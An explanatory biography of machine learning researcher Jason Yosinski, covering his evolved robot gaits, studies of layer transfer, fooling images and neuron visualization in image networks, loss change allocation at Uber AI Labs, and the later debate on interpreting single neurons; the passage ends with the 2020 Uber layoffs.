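# Jason Yosinski's career and research in machine learning

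## Who is Jason Yosinski, and how did he begin with walking robots?

Jason Yosinski is an American machine learning researcher whose best-known experiments and software show what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. He trained as a mechanical engineer, and his early doctoral research was on a four-legged robot that learned to walk. He now works at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he has co-written research on training language models to report their own misbehaviour.

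Yosinski studied at the California Institute of Technology from 2002 to 2006, worked as a research scientist at Numerica, an applied mathematics company, from 2007 to 2010, and did his doctorate in computer science at Cornell University from 2010 to 2016. During the doctorate he spent two periods at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he developed the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program for viewing the activity of a neural network's neurons. In 2016 he joined a startup, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought that year. He then helped start Uber AI Labs and stayed there until June 2020. He co-founded the open research group ML Collective that same month and the wind energy company Windscape AI in February 2022. He was still running Windscape in June 2024, when Super Data Science released the podcast episode *ML for Wind-Powered Energy Generation, with Dr. Jason Yosinski*, and he later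 moved to OpenAI. Most of these dates come from his curriculum vitae.

Yosinski calls much of this work "AI neuroscience". He used the term in a 2019 talk, where he said that people now build systems "more complicated than we can understand". Samsung Next wrote up the talk in *How Uber is using AI to study neural networks*.

### Two ways to train a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

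a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the connection strengths, b is a constant and f is the curve. The w's and b's are the network's parameters. A large network has billions of them, too many to choose by hand.

The usual way to find good parameters starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Training adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. This requires a formula that connects the parameters to the loss, so that a computer can calculate the gradient exactly.

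There is no such formula for a walking robot. How far it gets depends on friction, hot motors and slack in the joints, and an experimenter can only send it commands and measure the distance. An evolutionary algorithm needs only that measurement. It tests a population of candidates, keeps the best, varies them at random and tests the next generation. This requires many tests, and on a physical robot each test takes time and wears out parts.

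### From desert vehicles to Cornell

Yosinski earned a degree in mechanical engineering at Caltech, with a minor in control and dynamical systems. From 2004 to 2006 he was on the university's team for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency. By his account, he wrote the second-largest share of code among the team's 25 members. His contributions included a sensor that estimated how rough the ground was from the vehicle's jolts, and a module that planned paths and checked whether the vehicle could physically follow them. His senior thesis was on tracking roads with a laser range-finder.

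At Numerica he worked on estimation, inferring the true state of a system from noisy and incomplete measurements. His papers from those years cover tracking objects with sensor networks and detecting chemicals. He lists as one result an estimator whose error came close to the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance possible for an unbiased estimator. In his last year there, he also taught robotics, unpaid, to a class of 38 eighth graders in Pasadena.

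At Cornell, Yosinski's adviser was Hod Lipson, head of the Creative Machines Lab. Lipson had already worked in evolutionary robotics, which uses evolutionary algorithms to design robots' bodies and controllers. The International Society for Artificial Life's short history of the field describes how he and Jordan Pollack evolved robots that people could then physically build. In the same lab Yosinski met Jeff Clune, a postdoctoral researcher who had evolved gaits for simulated four-legged robots and who became Yosinski's most frequent collaborator over the next several years. Clune liked to stress how little human designers contributed to the results, as when he told the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun, "No human designed this—evolution did" (*The Scientist Jeff Clune Simulates Natural Selection in Robots 3 D Printing*, 2012).

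### The QuadraTot study

The walking robot began as a project for Cornell's artificial intelligence class, according to *QuadraTot*, the public code repository of Hidalgo, Nguyen and Yosinski. The three students worked with Clune, Lipson and Juan Cristobal Zagal to turn the project into a paper, *Evolving Robot Gaits in Hardware*, which they presented at the European Conference on Artificial Life in August 2011.

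QuadraTot is a small four-legged robot made of 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts. It has nine joints, two in each leg and one that twists the body along its midline. Each joint is driven by a servo, a motor that turns to a commanded angle. In the study, a gait is a function g(t) that gives the commanded position of every servo at time t. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in a trial of about 12 seconds. To measure it, the students put an infrared light on the robot's back and fixed a Wii remote, a game controller with an infrared camera, to the ceiling.

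Most work in evolutionary robotics takes place in simulation, where trials take little time and effort. But a gait that exploits an error in the simulator can fail on a real floor, a problem researchers call the reality gap, and many robots have no accurate simulator. The Cornell group therefore did all the learning on the robot itself.

They compared two approaches. In the first, a person writes down a formula for the gait with a few adjustable settings, such as how far the legs swing and how long a stride takes, and an algorithm searches for good settings. The group tried six such algorithms:

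- Random search tries settings at random and remembers the best. It served as the baseline.
- Uniform and Gaussian hill climbing, which count as two methods, start from the best settings so far, change them at random and keep any change that makes the robot go farther. They draw the random changes from different probability distributions.
- Policy gradient reinforcement learning tries several small variations around the current settings, estimates the gradient of the speed from the results and takes a step uphill.
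- The Nelder–Mead simplex method holds a small cluster of settings and keeps replacing the worst one, usually with its reflection through the middle of the others.
- The last algorithm, new in this study, fits a linear regression to the trials so far, which gives a rough map of how speed depends on the settings, and uses the map to choose what to try next.

The second approach dispensed with the formula. A neural network moved the legs, and an evolutionary algorithm called HyperNEAT designed the network.

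### How HyperNEAT designs a controller

In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (2013), Lee, Yosinski and colleagues reused the 2011 controller and explained how it works. Its neurons sit in three flat grids of three by four, one for input, one in the middle and one for output. The inputs are the angles that the controller requested from the nine joints a moment earlier, plus a sine and a cosine wave that set a rhythm. Nine of the outputs, each between −1 and 1, become the next angles for the servos. The network computes positions 160 times a second, and the software combines every four into one command, which gives the servos 40 commands a second and reduces violent reversals. Because the inputs are requested angles, not measured ones, the controller has no information about the legs' actual positions.

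If every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next grid, the controller has 288 connection strengths. Good gaits are regular, with left legs mirroring right legs or front legs repeating what back legs do. An evolutionary algorithm that varies each connection separately has to find the same pattern several times.

HyperNEAT evolves a second, smaller network instead, a compositional pattern-producing network, and uses it to generate the strengths. Every neuron in the controller has coordinates on its grid. For a possible connection from a neuron at (x₁, y₁) to one at (x₂, y₂), the algorithm feeds the coordinates into the pattern-producing network and reads off the strength:

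w = c(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

If the output falls below a threshold, the algorithm sets the strength to zero, which in effect removes the connection. It repeats this for every pair of neurons to complete the controller.

The regularity comes from the functions inside c. A bell-shaped function such as e^(−x²) has the same value at x = 2 and x = −2, so a pattern-producing network that passes x through it gives mirror-image connections the same strength. A sine function repeats, so it produces repeated modules. One small mutation in c can change the movement of all four legs together. The idea comes from developmental biology, where chemical gradients mark a cell's position in the embryo and so determine what it becomes.

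The pattern-producing networks evolve by an older algorithm, NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very simple networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections. It protects new designs from competition with highly tuned ones until evolution has had time to improve them. It also keeps a historical record of the genetic material, so it can sensibly cross two networks of different shapes.

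### What the robot learned

All six search algorithms found gaits faster than the one designed by hand, but only two, linear regression and Nelder–Mead, did better than random search. HyperNEAT did considerably better than all six, and its best gait was nearly nine times as fast as the hand-designed one.

The "nearly nine times" figure describes only the fastest gait from three HyperNEAT runs, which reached 9.7 centimetres per second. *Learning Fast Quadruped Robot Gaits with the RL PoWER Spline Parameterization* (Shen, Yosinski and colleagues, 2012) gives the average of the three runs' best gaits as 6.28 centimetres per second, between five and six times the hand-designed speed. The hand-designed gait was also easy to beat, since even random guessing found a faster one. The fastest gait from the formula-based searches reached 5.8 centimetres per second, so HyperNEAT's fastest was about 1.7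 times as fast. Some of that advantage may come from the neural network rather than the search, because a network can express movements that a formula with a few settings cannot.

The experiments used very few trials by the standards of evolutionary algorithms. Each HyperNEAT run had a population of nine and lasted 20 generations, for a total of 180 trials, or roughly 40 minutes of walking. The formula-based searches had 153 trials per run. The measurements were also noisy, so the same gait could score well once and badly the next time. The evolved gaits often demanded more force than the servos could give, and a safety mechanism then switched the servos off at unpredictable moments. Shen and colleagues concede that it is hard to gather enough trials on the robot to rank the methods properly.

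Later experiments on the same robot make it possible to say which of these problems mattered most. Kyrre Glette and colleagues at the University of Oslo built a simulator of QuadraTot in 2012, and Lee and colleagues ran HyperNEAT in it before moving the winning gaits to the real machine. Their comparison of the fastest gaits on Cornell's copy of the robot runs as follows:

| Method | Trials per run | Fastest gait (cm/s) |
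|---|---|---|
| Formula-based searches, on the robot (2011) | 153 | 5.8 |
| HyperNEAT, on the robot (2011) | 180 | 9.7 |
| RL PoWER, a reinforcement learning method, on the robot (2012) | 300 | 11.1 |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm, in simulation first (2012) | 60,000 | 13.8 |
| HyperNEAT, in simulation first (2013) | 40,000 | 14.5 |

To do 40,000 trials on the robot would take more than five days of walking without a pause. Lee and colleagues also ran HyperNEAT in the simulator with only the 180 trials it had had in 2011. The gaits averaged 7.9 centimetres per second, not significantly better than those evolved on the robot, whereas the full 40,000 trials brought the simulated average to 25.4. Noise had therefore done some harm at most, and the main obstacle in 2011 was the shortage of trials. (The 2013 team had also slowed the controller's beat and penalised jerky gaits, which probably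 helped.)

The reality gap remained, though. Most of the gaits that were fast in simulation did badly on the real robot, largely because its servos were too weak. Performance differed even between two copies of the same robot. Glette's best gait reached 17.8 centimetres per second on the copy in Oslo but never more than 13.8 on the one at Cornell.

The two papers also differ on how good the 2011 gaits looked. The 2011 abstract describes the best of them as complex but regular, with coordinated leg movements. Two years later, Lee, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote that evolving gaits directly on the hardware had not produced regularity, and that the gaits had not been impressive or natural. The later judgement is more credible because the group by then had smooth, symmetrical gaits for comparison.

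### Printable shapes and two chatbots

A pattern-producing network can describe a solid object as easily as it can describe a controller, if its inputs are points in space and its output determines where there is material. Clune, Yosinski, Eugene Doan and Lipson used this in EndlessForms, a website that opened in August 2011. Visitors picked the 3D shapes they liked, and the site bred the next generation from those, so selection was based on human taste instead of measured distance. Visitors could then order a 3D print of the result in materials from plastic to silver. In the site's first year, more than 40,000 visitors evaluated nearly three million objects.

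Yosinski received his first wide publicity the same month, for a much smaller project. For a class, he and a fellow student, Igor Labutov, had connected a chatbot to software for recognising and producing speech. They set up two copies, named them Alan and Sruthi, and filmed them talking to each other. The conversation turned to God and unicorns and became an argument. The BBC, the *Washington Post* and National Public Radio covered it.

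Yosinski connected the robots to his later research in a talk at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, given while he was a doctoral student. He began with robot gaits and 3D objects as examples of what a search can achieve by combining simple functions into complicated patterns. He then turned to neural networks that classify images, and to experiments on what their layers and individual neurons compute.

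## What did his experiments reveal inside image networks?

As a doctoral student, Yosinski studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Most were versions of AlexNet, the eight-layer network with 60 million parameters that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tabby cats and traffic lights. For any image, the network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, which researchers call the network's confidence, and the scores add up to 1.

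Researchers already had a fair idea of what the first and last layers of an image network do. The first layer almost always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever photographs the network trains on, and researchers suspect a bug if it doesn't. The last layer has one neuron per class and is useful only for those classes. Yosinski's first major study of image networks measured where between these layers the features change from general to specialised.

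### Moving layers between networks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs. The other authors were Lipson and Yoshua Bengio, a neural network researcher at the University of Montreal. They trained one network on each half. Then they moved layers from one to the other. To test the first three layers, for example, they did the following:

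1. They copied the first three layers of network A into a new network.
2. They froze those layers, so that further training could not change them.
3. They filled the other five layers with random numbers and trained them on B.

If the new network classifies B as well as the original network B does, the three copied layers must compute something useful for both halves. Worse performance would suggest that those layers had specialised in A.

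The group also ran a control. They copied the first three layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on B's task. The copied layers had been trained on the same task, so any loss of accuracy must come from separating them from their original upper layers. The group repeated both procedures for every depth from one layer to seven, and also tested fine-tuning, in which the copied layers kept learning. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor.

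A network trained from scratch on one half of the data classified 62.5% of its test photographs correctly. Transferring the first two layers from a network trained on the other half caused almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly when the third layer was also transferred, and fell more from the fourth layer onwards.

But the control networks also lost accuracy when the cut came after layers three to six, most of all at four and five, even though they kept their own early layers and were retrained on their original task. Yosinski and his co-authors concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that the upper layers could not relearn that fit while the lower ones stayed fixed. They called this fragile co-adaptation, and it accounts for most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven there is little left to relearn, so the control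 recovers and most of the loss comes from specialisation. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked much more specialised than they are.

The similarity of the tasks also mattered. In another version, the group put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 natural classes in the other, sorting 68 doubtful cases by hand. By the last layer they copied, accuracy had dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even so, layers copied from a dissimilar task worked better than random ones. With three or more layers of frozen random numbers, the network did little better than guessing.

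Fine-tuning gave the result with the most practical use. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Extra training time does not explain the gains, which were still 1.4% and 1.7% over control networks given the same extra time. Until then, researchers had usually borrowed layers because they had too few photographs for the new task, but here the new task had hundreds of thousands. The gains are small, though, and they come from one network design with few runs at each depth, which is why the group averaged over several depths.

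### Images that fool a network

The transfer study showed which layers are reusable, but not what their neurons detect. One way to find out is to search for images that a network classifies with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoping to get recognisable pictures. They mostly got static and abstract patterns, which the network labelled as lions, starfish or baseballs with up to 99.99% confidence. Anh Nguyen of the University of Wyoming led the work, which the three presented at a major computer vision conference in 2015.

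Researchers already knew that a change too small for people to see could make a network mislabel a photograph. Nguyen's fooling images show the opposite failure, in which a network assigns a label with near-total confidence to an image where people see nothing familiar.

The group made most of the images with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for any class, it replaces that image, so a low-scoring lizard image can eventually be mutated into the best dog image.

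They described the images to the algorithm in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel mutates separately. In the indirect version, a pattern-producing network like those used for the robot gaits generates the whole image, which gives symmetrical and repeating shapes. They tried both versions on AlexNet and on LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits.

| Network | How the image varies | Generations | Median confidence |
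|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern-producing network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pattern-producing network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but evolution still produced images that scored at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes. The group also used gradient ascent, which computes how each pixel affects the score and adjusts all the pixels to raise it. This method, too, produced mostly unrecognisable images that scored 99.99% confidence.

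The patterned images had features of the objects the networks classified them as. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Many images repeated one motif, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. A network that had learned the overall shape of an animal should have become less confident with each extra pair of ears, since a real animal has only one pair. The researchers inferred that the networks rely more on local details than on global structure.

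Their main explanation was that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. It divides the space of all possible images into one region per class, and these regions are far larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "lion" region and look nothing like a lion. A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself, so it could lower its confidence in a label when the image is unlikely. Yosinski had worked on a generative model with Bengio earlier in 2014, but the models of that time could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

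To make the networks harder to fool, the group retrained them with fooling images added to the training data under a separate label. This failed for LeNet, even after 15 rounds in which the group kept adding the latest fooling images until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Evolution still found new ones that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better for AlexNet, whose median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round with 9,000 fooling images.

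The AlexNet result is weaker than it looks. The researchers also tested the retrained network on 70 patterned images that people had bred on a public website and others could recognise, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to spot the style of images made by pattern-producing networks, which is different from learning to assign low confidence to unfamiliar images.

### The toolbox and the face detector

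Yosinski said on the Super Data Science podcast that his next work began as a weekend project during a summer placement, because nobody had made a live plot of what happens inside a network as it processes video. It became the Deep Visualization Toolbox, open-source software that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). The program takes video from a user's webcam and draws the activations of every layer as they change.

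The network's fifth layer has 256 filters. Each produces a 13 by 13 grid of activations, one for each region of the image, and the toolbox shows the grid as a small grey picture with bright spots where the filter responds. People usually call such a filter a neuron, although strictly it is 169 copies of one neuron, each applied to a different region.

The best-known example is channel 151. When a face appears in front of the camera, a bright spot appears in the matching part of the channel's grid and follows the face. The channel responds to the faces of people, cats and lions in different poses and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network presumably learned to detect them because they help to identify other things in the photographs. Yosinski and his co-authors also found detectors for text, flowers and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers. This surprised them, because they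 had expected each concept to be spread over many neurons.

The last three layers were much less steady. When the camera showed a person and none of the 1,000 classes, the confidence scores fluctuated, often only because of webcam noise. The group had expected them to stay low and constant for every class.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The second tool in the 2015 paper draws an image for any chosen neuron, by activation maximization. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

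x* = the x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that is large for images unlike real photographs. Without R, this is gradient ascent as in the fooling study, and the result is usually static. The authors suggest a reason. In the first layer, filters for fine stripes have much weaker activations than filters for broad ones, on average 5.4 against 90 at the two extremes. Later layers may need stronger connections to the fine filters to make any use of them, and the gradient then favours fine detail in the image. They present this as one tentative hypothesis.

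In practice the program does not calculate R. It starts from some initial image, takes a small step that raises the activation, corrects the image slightly, and repeats:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the size of the step and r is the correction. The group used four corrections, which do the work of the penalty:

- **Decay** multiplies every pixel value by a number just below 1, r(x) = (1 − θ)x, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate.
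- **Blur** smooths the image every few steps and removes fine static.
- **Clipping faint pixels** sets the weakest pixels to zero, which here means the average colour of ImageNet photographs at that point. Otherwise every corner of the image fills with some pattern that helps the neuron a little.
- **Clipping unimportant pixels** sets to zero the pixels that affect the neuron least. Measuring this exactly would take one run of the network for each of more than 50,000 pixels, so the program estimates it by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, adding up the three colours and ignoring the sign.

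Each correction helps on its own but can ruin the image if it is too strong. The group tried 300 random combinations, looked at the results and kept four. They report that with these four, a person can nearly always guess which class an output neuron stands for.

This changed how they interpreted the fooling images. None of the four corrections contains any information about beetles, yet the images for beetle classes had coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, which must have come from the network. So a classifier that could recognise jaguars by their spots alone also seems to store, to some extent, the fact that they have four legs. The fooling study had found unrecognisable images partly because little in its search kept it close to realistic ones.

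Nguyen, Yosinski and others improved the pictures in 2016. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched for inputs to a generator network trained to produce realistic images, instead of searching raw pixels. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started the search from averages of different groups of photographs and found that one neuron can respond to several kinds of image. The "grocery store" neuron, for example, responds to rows of fruit, to a cashier and to a shop front seen from the car park.

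### What the pictures prove

A picture made this way activates the neuron most strongly only among the images that the penalty favours. The same class neuron can produce static or a recognisable gorilla, depending on the penalty, R, and the researchers chose R because the results looked good to people. The generator networks produce more natural pictures, but they have learned what natural images look like, so realistic detail is no longer good evidence about the network under study.

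The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes two further criticisms: people pick the best images to show, and the results depend heavily on the image the search starts from. The 2015 paper says that its main examples are hand-picked, but it also prints one image for every filter in the five convolutional layers. Dependence on the starting image is a limitation if a single picture is supposed to sum up a neuron. Nguyen's multifaceted method used this dependence by choosing the starting images deliberately.

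Another difficulty is that the images that activate a neuron most may not show everything it responds to. One filter in the fifth layer seemed to detect dog faces, and the nine training images that activated it most were all consistent with that. In the live toolbox, it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Some of the synthetic images hinted at the flowers, but the top nine photographs did not.

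In 2024, Yosinski made a similar point about his own face detector. He told Super Data Science that the group knew it responded strongly to faces, but not how it would respond to something only slightly like a face, or what later layers did with the signal. The next layer has about 4,000 neurons, and he doubted that anyone could look through them all and claim to understand it. He still thought visualization teaches newcomers quickly and helps practitioners debug a faulty network. But he did not expect it to give people a complete understanding of what happens inside a network, and said it had not done so yet.

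### Do single neurons have one job?

By then many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

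In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He calls the retrained network "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". This result is the most direct challenge to Yosinski's forecast because it concerns an image network much like the ones Yosinski studied.

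The claim is more cautious for language models. Cammarata estimates that in one of them, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The audits are preliminary, and he says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Yosinski also said he did not know what his face detector was doing when it activated weakly.

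Anthropic published a different kind of test in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a language model's output. They checked their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not confirm the 90% figure, since a neuron can add one concept at a time and still be active in unrelated situations. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Gospel writer.

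Goodfire's follow-up is more measured than the title of Cammarata's essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and cite Nguyen's 2016 work as an early observation of the problem. Unlike the picture studies, they also tested their descriptions by prediction. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations.

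Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a whole model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another problem, which Yosinski raised, is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if nearly all of these neurons have one clear job, researchers still have to work out how they act together.

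## What did he do at Uber, ML Collective and Windscape AI?

At Uber, Yosinski and his colleagues measured which parts of a network learn at each step of training. The Deep Visualization Toolbox, by contrast, shows what happens inside a trained network.

He came to Uber through Geometric Intelligence, a startup he joined in March 2016 as vice president of machine learning. According to Robotics 24/7's *Uber Launches AI Lab, Buys Geometric Intelligence*, its four founders were Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and the company's chief executive; Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning professor at Cambridge; Douglas Bemis, a neurolinguist; and Kenneth Stanley, co-inventor of the NEAT algorithm that had helped evolve Yosinski's robot gaits. They wanted to use ideas from cognitive science to help machines learn from less data. When Uber bought it, the company was two years old and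 had 15 staff, including Jeff Clune, but had reportedly published no research and offered no product, as Marinova wrote in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of* (2016).

Jeff Holden, Uber's chief product officer, announced the purchase on 5 December 2016 in *Founding Uber AI Labs* (2016). The startup's staff became the core of the new lab. Yosinski's curriculum vitae lists him as a researcher and manager at Uber AI Labs from March 2016, nine months before the lab existed, so he evidently counts the startup as part of it. He writes that he demonstrated the startup's technology to Uber before the purchase and helped the lab grow from 14 people to more than 120. Fortune (2017) reported that Ghahramani replaced Marcus as director in March 2017.

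Holden expected the lab to help with routes, arrival times and driverless vehicles. Some of Yosinski's work did this kind of thing, including a 2017 paper on forecasting extreme events such as surges in demand for rides, but most of it was about neural networks in general. With Rosanne Liu, another researcher at the lab, he led a group called Deep Collective, which met weekly to discuss its members' work. People from other parts of Uber could join.

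### Giving each parameter its share of the loss

Most people who train a network watch one number, the loss, and hope it falls. Yosinski told Super Data Science that if he secretly set half of one layer to zero, the loss would probably still fall and the network's owner might never notice. "Why don't we have the oscilloscope for training?" he asked. An oscilloscope plots an electrical signal as it changes, so engineers can see where a circuit goes wrong.

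His group's attempt at such an instrument was loss change allocation. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided every change in the loss among the network's parameters. Janice Lan led the work, and the other authors were Hattie Zhou and Yosinski. At each training step, a parameter's share is roughly

share = gradient × step

The step is how far the parameter moved. Suppose a network has only two parameters:

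| Parameter | Gradient | Step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Second | −1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Both | | | −0.15 |

The loss falls by about 0.15. The first parameter has a negative share, which means its movement lowered the loss, while the second moved in a direction that raised it. A parameter's share is zero if it doesn't move or if its gradient is zero where it moves.

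The shares add up to the change in the loss and have the same units, so it makes sense to total them over a neuron, a layer or a whole training run. Simpler measures, such as how far each parameter has moved, don't have this property, and they don't show whether the movement lowered or raised the loss.

The simple product is exact only if the gradient stays constant during the step, which it rarely does. The group therefore used a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step:

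average gradient = (start + 4 × middle + end) / 6

If the result was still too rough, they split the step into smaller pieces. In one network, the simple product overstated the total fall in the loss by nearly 1,200%, while the weighted average was off by about 0.03%.

Loss change allocation takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs the gradient over the entire training set at every step and every midpoint between steps, while ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. For example, the group trained ResNet-20, a small image network with 273,066 parameters, for 5,000 steps, which produced nearly 1.4 billion shares. The extra gradients took 18 to 20 seconds per step, or more than a day in total on a single graphics processor, so the group divided the work among four.

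### Why half the parameters go the wrong way

Lan and her co-authors tested four small networks, two on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On an average step, between 50% and 58% of the parameters that had any effect on the loss helped. In ResNet-20 with the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, the figure was 50.7%. Nor did a fixed minority of parameters do all the useful work, since a typical parameter helped on about half the steps and hurt on the rest. (Samsung Next, in its summary of Yosinski's 2019 talk, applies the 50% figure to layers, but it describes parameters.)

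The group attributes much of this to oscillation. A parameter behaves a little like a ball rolling in a valley whose lowest point is the value that minimizes the loss. It lowers the loss on the way down, overshoots, raises the loss as it climbs the other side, and then turns back. In ResNet-20, the average parameter reversed direction every 6.7 steps. The valley also shifts because the other parameters are moving.

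The even split is less bad than it sounds, because it counts every parameter equally, however small its effect, and the effects were very uneven. The largest shares contributed about three times as much as they would if the shares followed a bell curve. A higher percentage of helpful parameters isn't necessarily better, either. When the group calculated each step from 5,000 photographs, a tenth of the training set, 56.2% of the parameters helped, but the network did significantly worse on new photographs.

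### Layers that do harm

The more surprising result came from adding up each layer's shares over the whole of training. In ten runs of ResNet-20, the movements of the first and last layers consistently raised the loss overall, while those of every other layer lowered it.

The group tried freezing harmful layers to keep them from changing during training. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values ended its harm, but the layers next to it then helped less, and the network was no better overall. Freezing the last layer also made the neighbouring layers help less, but the gain was larger than that loss, and the network did better on both its training photographs and new ones.

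Noise can't explain why a layer would go backwards on average, because a random batch of examples gives the right gradient on average. Lan and colleagues suggested that the last layer reacts too late. Their training method used momentum, which mixes the gradients of earlier steps into each new step to smooth out the path. With the usual setting of 0.9, the information behind each step is on average nine steps old:

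momentum = delay / (delay + 1)

If all the layers are swinging back and forth and the last one lags behind, it keeps correcting for a situation that the other layers have already changed. The group tested this by lowering only the last layer's momentum, which cut its delay from nine steps to zero. The last layer went from hurting to helping a great deal, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, but the layers next to it began to hurt. This is good evidence that timing determines which layer gets the credit, and weaker evidence that better timing would make the whole network learn faster.

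Freezing the last layer doesn't always help. In AllCNN, the other photograph network, the last layer was also harmful, but freezing it made the loss worse. The two simpler digit networks had no harmful layers, and neither did AllCNN when the group trained it with Adam, another common training method. In 2024 Yosinski told Super Data Science that freezing works "not every time, but actually quite a lot", and that he wouldn't be surprised if the researchers who had studied it recommended always doing it. The paper's results don't justify that much optimism, and the earlier study that he and his co-authors cite supports a weaker claim, that some networks do no worse with a frozen last layer.

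He gave a second explanation for why it might work. The last layer normally learns to turn the activations below it into one score per class. If its random connections are frozen, each class corresponds to a random direction in the space of those activations, and the rest of the network learns to produce activations in that direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the classes are easy to tell apart.

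Yosinski presented the project in his 2019 talk as an example of "AI neuroscience", which his biography on the Super Data Science site defines as the study of the fundamental properties and behaviours of AI systems. The comparison fits the method well, because the group recorded activity, found a part that behaved oddly, and interfered with it to see what changed. They also had a great advantage over people who study brains, since they could record every parameter at every step. Even so, Yosinski called the results "more or less a huge mess", with so much data that it was hard to draw a clear story from it. He considered the oscilloscope only partly built. The group had also tested the method only on small image networks, and the full gradient takes too much computation for the method to be practical on a large language model without some approximation.

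### Steering a language model

Yosinski also co-wrote *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020), which introduced a method for controlling the topic or tone of a language model's text without retraining the model. The method adds a small classifier that scores how well the text fits, for example, a positive tone, and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the model's activations before it generates each word. Activation maximization similarly uses a gradient to raise a score without changing the model's parameters, but it adjusts an image.

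### The layoffs, and why he left research

In May 2020 Uber announced that it would cut another 3,000 jobs and close AI Labs. It said it needed to reduce costs and concentrate on its core business, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *[Uber] Massive lay off at Uber AI* (2020). Yosinski lost his job. He recalled that Uber let go of everyone in Deep Collective, or all but one person.

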